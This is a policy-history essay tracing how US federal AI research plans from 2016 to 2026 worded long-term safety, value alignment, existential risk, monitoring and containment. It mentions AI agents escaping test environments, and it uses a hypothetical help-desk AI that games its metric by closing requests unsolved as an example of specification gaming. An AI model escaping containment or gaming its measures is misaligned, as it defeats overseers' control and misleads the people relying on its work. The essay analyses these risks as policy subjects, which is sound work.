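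The plan's lack of funding is well documented, and the scarcity of matching federal programmes in later years fits the explanation that officials accepted the paragraph because it cost nothing. But no official is on record as having accepted it for that reason. Low cost can also explain only why people did not object, not why the drafters chose this topic, since it applied equally to every other topic in the plan and to many they left out.

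#### Research managers wrote the plan

People with different jobs wrote the two documents. The task force that wrote the research plan consisted mostly of people who ran or funded research, and its co-chair Jason Matheny had written about the risk of human extinction. People in such jobs are used to treating an unsolved problem as something to fund, even when it may not matter for decades.

The subcommittee behind the policy report had a wider membership, which included the Treasury, the Department of Labor and the Council of Economic Advisers. Some of them had other priorities. Jason Furman, who chaired the council, said in July 2016 that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. A group that had to advise on jobs, regulation and weapons as well as research might give a distant risk less weight.

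The membership lists are public, but the members' effect on the text is conjecture. Matheny might have proposed the paragraph, defended it or only read it in a draft. The two groups also overlapped, since Garris and several agencies took part in both.

#### It was too short to draw opposition

Two sentences at the end of a strategy are easy to overlook, especially since the research plan received less press than the policy report (Computing Community Consortium, 2016). Even MIRI devoted its commentary to the policy report, though its field had supplied many of the ideas in the research plan's paragraph.

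Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the policy report's discussion of superintelligence is also brief and people noticed it. Wording may have mattered more. The research plan's paragraph on long-term safety doesn't mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of human control. It reads like a list of software engineering problems, apart from the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which appears in quotation marks. Someone who thought killer robots were science fiction could still have seen the point of a system that checks whether its own behaviour has changed.

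This is the most speculative of the five explanations. It would take review comments or early drafts to show that anyone considered opposing the passage, or that a longer version would have met resistance. Reading drafts closely was also part of the agency reviewers' job, and they may have noticed the passage and agreed with it.

#### The two documents did not conflict

Deferring policy is consistent with funding research, and the policy report supports both in the same paragraph. The research plan likewise described general AI as decades away. It presented its subject as the research needed "to help define and advance policies" for safe and beneficial AI, which places research before policy.

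The subcommittee that requested the research plan and NITRD, which produced it, both belonged to the Committee on Technology. That committee had sponsored the policy report and judged fears of superintelligence to be a poor basis for policy. The report's summary also asks practitioners to ensure that AI systems stay "consistent with human values and aspirations", which is close to what the research plan called value alignment.

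The same beliefs can support research but not regulation. Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that the fears are justified. Suppose also that, if they are, a $100 million research programme has a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe. The programme then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing one overall, so it is worth its cost if the catastrophe would do more than $1 trillion of damage, about a twentieth of what the American economy produced in 2016.

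If a regulation had the same chance of success but cost the economy $100 billion, the damage would have to exceed $1,000 trillion to justify it. That is more than ten times the world's annual output. Someone with these beliefs could sensibly fund the research and put off the regulation.

The result depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If future generations count, as in Matheny's 2007 article, extinction might be a large enough loss to justify the regulation too. Neither of the 2016 documents contains such a calculation, so this reasoning shows that the position is coherent but not how officials reached it.

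The 2019 update also kept research separate from policy, and was more explicit about regulation than the 2016 plan. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that the update "does not describe or recommend policy or regulatory actions" on the governance or use of AI, although the Council expected research to inform reasonable rules later.

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), which made AI a research priority for agencies, does not mention long-term risk, general AI, superintelligence or value alignment. It refers to the "safe testing and deployment" of AI and to safety protections when agencies share data, models and computing resources, and it calls for technical standards that make systems reliable and less vulnerable to attack. Under its section on regulation, officials are to consider how to reduce barriers to the use of AI while protecting civil liberties,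 privacy and security.

Four months later the same administration reprinted the long-term safety paragraph in its updated research plan. This fits the view that long-term safety was acceptable as a research topic but absent from policy. However, the administration may not have intended the contrast, since the update kept nearly all of the old text.

The best-supported of the five explanations is that the two documents are consistent, because the policy report itself recommends both steps. But this explanation does not show how the government would have moved from research to policy, since the 2016 documents do not specify any research finding, level of AI capability or date that should have led officials to reconsider.

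## What became of the wording after 2019?

The 2023 update dropped the long-term safety paragraph and its four research directions. Officials replaced the paragraph with one of about the same length that names existential risk from artificial general intelligence and calls for more research, without suggesting what to study. The second Trump administration then set out to replace the 2023 plan. It announced in July 2025 that the new plan would prioritize AI interpretability, control and robustness, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign of its release.

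### The 2023 text beside the old one

In 2019, officials kept the 2016 wording and put their new material in boxes. For the 2023 update, they rewrote Strategy 4 and reduced its five research areas to two, "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI". They dropped the heading on long-term safety along with others. Explainability, which had come first in the old Strategy 4, was now covered mainly in the strategy on ethics, and trust mainly in the one on how people work with AI.

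The new passage on the long term comes at the end of "Building Safe AI". In it, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that "long-term risks remain" and named three:

- the existential risk associated with developing artificial general intelligence "through self-modifying AI or other means";
- the "deep entangling" of AI in all parts of daily life, which might cause large societal or environmental problems that are hard or impossible to predict;
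- specification gaming, in which a system learns to meet numerical requirements but avoids doing the task that people wanted.

The council added that these risks were hard to quantify and needed more research. It did not define existential risk, which usually means the risk of human extinction or of a disaster from which humanity could never recover. It cited no source for any of the three.

| Wording in 2016 and 2019 | Nearest wording in 2023 |
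|---|---|
| Heading on long-term safety and value alignment | No heading; the passage falls under "Building Safe AI" |
| Recursive self-improvement | "Self-modifying AI", as one route to artificial general intelligence |
| Monitors that check behaviour against the designers' goals | A general call for methods of monitoring AI |
| Confinement during evaluation | Nothing in Strategy 4 |
| Value learning | Nothing in Strategy 4; Strategy 2 wants AI teammates that anticipate people's intentions |
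| Value frameworks provably resistant to self-modification | Formal verification that could give "assurances of safety", with no mention of values |

The 2023 text also dropped containment, one of the 2019 additions. The 2019 plan had called for safe and secure methods for the "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment of AI", while the 2023 text calls for methods of "creating, evaluating, deploying, and monitoring AI". The two lists are so alike that someone probably edited the older one and replaced containment with monitoring. Monitoring makes more sense for a product already in use, but it is a weaker safeguard because it may only report what containment would have prevented. The 2023 text kept the 2019 demand for methods that scale, though the council now tied it to the growing size of datasets and models.

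The notes to the new Strategy 4 also omit the four works on AI safety that the 2016 plan cited. Four of the seven notes cite the same report on a government workshop about AI and cybersecurity.

The subject also became harder to find. The contents page named it in 2019 but now lists only the two new headings, and the executive summary describes Strategy 4 in terms of testing and cybersecurity.

### What the change gained and lost

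The 2016 paragraph did not mention general AI or extinction, and the policy report mentioned them mainly to play down the danger. In 2023 a federal research plan described existential risk as a problem that needed research, without calling it too remote to matter.

The words "or other means" are also an improvement, because they cover a dangerous system however it comes about. The old wording about self-modification did not cover engineers training larger networks on more data, which was the main reason the most capable systems had improved by 2023.

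The 2016 plan listed four research topics on long-term safety, and the 2023 plan has no such list. An official at the National Science Foundation who wanted to open a small programme in this area could have used the 2016 plan to invite proposals on each topic. The 2023 plan describes which outcomes to worry about, but it would not have helped the official decide whether to fund better test environments, forecasts of AI progress or studies of how societies come to depend on machines.

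One advantage of the looser 2023 mandate is that an official could fund topics missing from the 2016 list, such as systems that accept correction or shutdown. But the council could have revised the list instead of dropping it. Monitoring and confinement, which were on the list, became pressing within three years, when AI agents escaped from test environments.

The 2023 plan listed specification gaming as a long-term risk, although the 2016 plan had treated a closely related problem, goal misspecification, as a difficulty with present-day systems. Specification gaming is also much easier to measure than the other two risks. Suppose a company rewards an AI help desk for closing requests quickly, and the system begins to close 5% of them without solving anything. A reviewer who checks 50 closed requests at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one such case (1 − 0.95^50), and a larger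 sample would show how common the problem is. The risk of extinction can't be measured by sampling in this way. The council described all the risks as difficult to quantify, when it could have asked for a benchmark for specification gaming straight away.

### Where "alignment" went

The word survived in two other places, with different meanings.

In the part of Strategy 4 on security, the council listed open questions for AI security as a field of study, including "appropriate metrics for goal alignment", protection against attacks, and the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. It took the list from the June 2020 cybersecurity workshop report.

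The plan's definitions partly explain this seemingly odd placement. The 2023 update defines safety as mitigating new harm that a system might produce, and security as monitoring the system's integrity. Checking whether a system still has its intended goals could count as monitoring its integrity. On that reading, the metrics are the closest remaining equivalent of the self-monitoring that the 2016 plan called for, since self-monitoring would need some such measure.

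But a metric for goal alignment is itself a numerical requirement. If developers train a system to score well on it, the system may learn to raise the score without becoming better aligned. The council had described this as specification gaming a few lines earlier, but the update does not connect it to the metrics. It also does not explain whether the metrics are for catching goals that an attacker has altered, goals that went wrong in training, or both.

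The other place is Strategy 3, on ethics, where the council called for research on how to design "values-aligned AI systems". It meant public values such as equity, fairness, privacy and autonomy, and it wanted designers to consider several at once because they can conflict. It drew on a field called values in design, which tries to build protection for rights and values into technology from the start. This differs from value learning, since a hiring program could protect applicants' privacy and treat groups fairly, as the council wanted, and still select for something other than what the employer meant by a good candidate.

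The 2023 approach addresses disagreement about values, which the 2016 paragraph left out. The council wanted research on how to involve the public in decisions about AI, and on AI that societies with different legal and political commitments could adapt.

### Who wrote the 2023 text

The update lists a writing team of 27 officials:

- NIST: Craig Greenberg, William Harrison, Robert Hickernell, Pavel Piliptchak, Craig Schlenoff, Ram Sriram, Elham Tabassi, Mary Theofanos, James Warren and Megan Zimmerman
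- National Institutes of Health: Allison Dennis and Zhiyong Lu
- Department of Energy: Jonnie Bradley and Steven Lee
- Department of State: Jillian Mammino and Adria Schwarber
- Department of Agriculture: Ann Stapleton and Steven Thomson
- One each from nine other bodies: Gil Alterovitz (Veterans Affairs), Faisal D'Souza (NITRD), Kyle Fox (National Institute of Justice), David Kuehn (Transportation), Michael Littman (National Science Foundation), Aaron Mannes (Homeland Security), Nikunj Oza (NASA), Richard Paladino (Missile Defense Agency) and Jay Vietas (National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health)

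D'Souza and Oza had served on the 2016 task force, and Kuehn and Schlenoff had helped it, so at least four of the writers had worked on the plan where the old paragraph first appeared. DARPA and IARPA both had seats on that task force but had nobody on the later team.

As in 2016, the list does not match names to sections. A note in Strategy 3's discussion of values-aligned design cites an article by Mannes, so he may have worked on that part. The passage on existential risk has no such clue.

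NIST, the measurement laboratory, supplied ten of the 27 writers. In January 2023 it had published its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. The drafters made their definitions of safety and security consistent with the framework, and they described the fundamental question of Strategy 4 as how much testing is enough. A team with so many measurement specialists might well have preferred metrics and testing to speculative research on self-modifying software. This is a guess, and it does not explain why the same team wrote about existential risk.

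### What the public had asked for

OSTP had asked for comments in February 2022 and received just over 60 responses, most of which touched on ethics or safety and security. Two are relevant to the change in wording.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University made 15 recommendations, the first of which was to "adopt caution" in long-term research that could lead to "general purpose" or "human-like" AI. Jason Matheny, co-chair of the 2016 task force, founded CSET in 2019 but left for the White House before it submitted these comments.

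The council did not take this advice in Strategy 1, where it would have mattered most. It kept "the vision of general-purpose AI" as an aim and described large models such as GPT-4 as a development towards it. It did want safeguards for such models, and research on what AI can and cannot do. The problems it listed there were invented facts, bias, attacks, privacy and outputs that nobody can explain. It did not mention the existential risk it described twelve pages later. The drafters may not have meant the same thing by "general-purpose AI" and "artificial general intelligence". If they did, the council called for research towards a technology in one strategy and warned in another that it might be catastrophic. That position is defensible, but it requires an explanation of how the two programmes should keep pace with each other.

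The other response came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies extreme risks. Its *RFI Response* (2022) quoted a sentence from elsewhere in the 2016 plan that called value alignment "an open research area". The institute agreed, but asked "to whom specifically are AI systems aligned?" One of its examples was software that sets unpredictable schedules for low-wage workers. Such software may do exactly what the employer wants, so better value learning would not help the workers unless the designers also decided that the workers' interests counted. The institute argued that a system built to support one person needs a fundamentally different design from one built to support society as a whole.

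On Strategy 4, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked for forward-looking safety research. It expected some current methods to keep working as AI became more capable and others to need adapting. It also warned that widely used general-purpose systems could make catastrophic harm more likely.

Strategy 3's attention to competing values partly addresses the institute's question, and the warning about entangled AI resembles its concern about systems in wide use. Both resemblances are too general to show borrowing, and the notes to Strategies 3 and 4 cite neither the institute nor CSET. Neither response explains the deletion of the four research directions. The update mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released a year after the comments arrived, so the drafters were still changing the text well after the public had commented.

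### The request for a replacement

On 29 April 2025 the government asked for comments again, in the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Officials asked how the "previous administration's" plan "can be rewritten" to keep the United States dominant in AI. In 2018 they had asked which aims to add, remove or modify.

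As in 2016, the plan was to concentrate on areas that industry was unlikely to address. Officials offered about a dozen examples, including architectures beyond deep learning, AI for scientific discovery, and research into "AI standards, security and reliability". None mentions long-term safety, value alignment or existential risk. The National Science Foundation said in its notice that many other areas could be relevant, so respondents were free to raise these subjects. It also asked for priorities over the next three to five years, which could discourage proposals about distant risks, although research started in that period can produce results much later.

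NITRD published 332 responses in June 2025, roughly five times as many as in 2022. It also planned to consider the 10,068 comments it had received on a broader AI Action Plan.

One respondent to the 2025 request, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wanted the new plan to make "unlocking AI" the guiding goal of federal research. In its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ITIF observed that the plan "has always reflected the priorities of the administration". That fits the 2023 plan well enough, and the 2025 request explicitly broke with the previous government. The 2019 update is a partial exception because it largely reprinted the Obama-era text.

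### What the Action Plan promised

The White House released the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), OSTP was to lead a new R&D strategic plan "to guide Federal AI research investments". The new plan was to prioritize "fundamental advancements in AI interpretability, control, and robustness" and research on new paradigms that could make AI more capable.

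The administration set the second priority because people poorly understand how the most advanced systems work inside. Engineers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, so its behaviour is hard to predict and it is risky to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The administration wanted more dependable AI so that it could use AI more, and its argument did not involve extinction or runaway self-improvement.

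The research may be much the same whatever the motive. For example, a method for reading a model's internal workings could show that an attacker has tampered with the model, or that the model has learned a goal nobody intended.

| Direction in the 2016 paragraph | Nearest priority in the Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Self-monitoring | Interpretability, which could show a monitor more than outward behaviour does |
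| Confinement during evaluation | Control, depending on what the word covers |
| Value learning | None |
| Values that survive self-modification | None |

It is unclear what "control" means in the Action Plan, because the section on the subject does not define it. Among AI safety researchers, the term often means measures that prevent serious harm even if a system's goals are wrong, which would include confinement. But the section also proposes a public contest to test AI systems for "use control", among other things, which could mean controlling who can use them.

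The word "alignment" had meanwhile acquired a political sense. In its section on free speech, the Action Plan calls for a federal AI centre to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". The same section calls for AI that upholds American values and is free of ideological bias. Federal AI policy still addressed values, but it was now concerned more with what chatbots tell people than with whether machines pursue the goals their designers intended.

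The new commitment was firmer than anything in the earlier plans in one respect, because it named the agencies responsible, which the 2016 paragraph had not done. In AGORA's copy of the Action Plan, DARPA leads a technology programme on interpretability, control and robustness, with help from the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute). However, the Action Plan gave the programme no budget or deadline.

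### Had the new plan appeared by December 2026?

No new plan appears to have been published. On 28 October 2026, the latest step towards a plan listed on the web page of NITRD's AI research working group was still the April 2025 request. On 4 December, the White House page for OSTP news listed ten items going back to May 2026, none of which was an AI research plan.

Neither page settles the matter. The working group's page lists requests for comment and workshops but omits even the 2019 and 2023 plans, so it might not list a new one either. The OSTP page omits a research strategy that the office issued in August 2026. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations in the Action Plan and found that by 27 August 2026 the government had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine. It could not verify the other 33 from public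 evidence. It describes many federal initiatives from the year but does not mention the R&D plan. A national plan with three predecessors would be hard to publish unnoticed, so its absence from all three sources is fairly good evidence that it had not come out.

If the new plan was still being prepared in December 2026, it was late. The 2019 update appeared about eight months after its comment period closed, and the 2023 update about fourteen months after. By December 2026, eighteen months had passed since comments closed on the new plan. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 also requires an update at least every three years, so one was due by May 2026.

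The August strategy, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), meets a separate legal requirement and is not the missing plan. It covers research ranging from submarines to biotechnology and lists three priority areas for battlefield dominance: AI and autonomy, undersea warfare, and space. Large research programmes also went ahead without the plan. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science.

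By October 2026, the working group that had drafted the 2019 update was called the Super Intelligence R&D Interagency Working Group. NITRD used "SI" where it had once written "AI", even in describing the group's founding in 2018. The 2016 policy report had set aside the idea of superintelligence. The new name seems to be a relabelling of the same research, and NITRD's page has nothing about the risks once associated with superintelligence.

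The 2023 passage on existential risk therefore remains the latest published wording, in a plan that the government has said it intends to rewrite.
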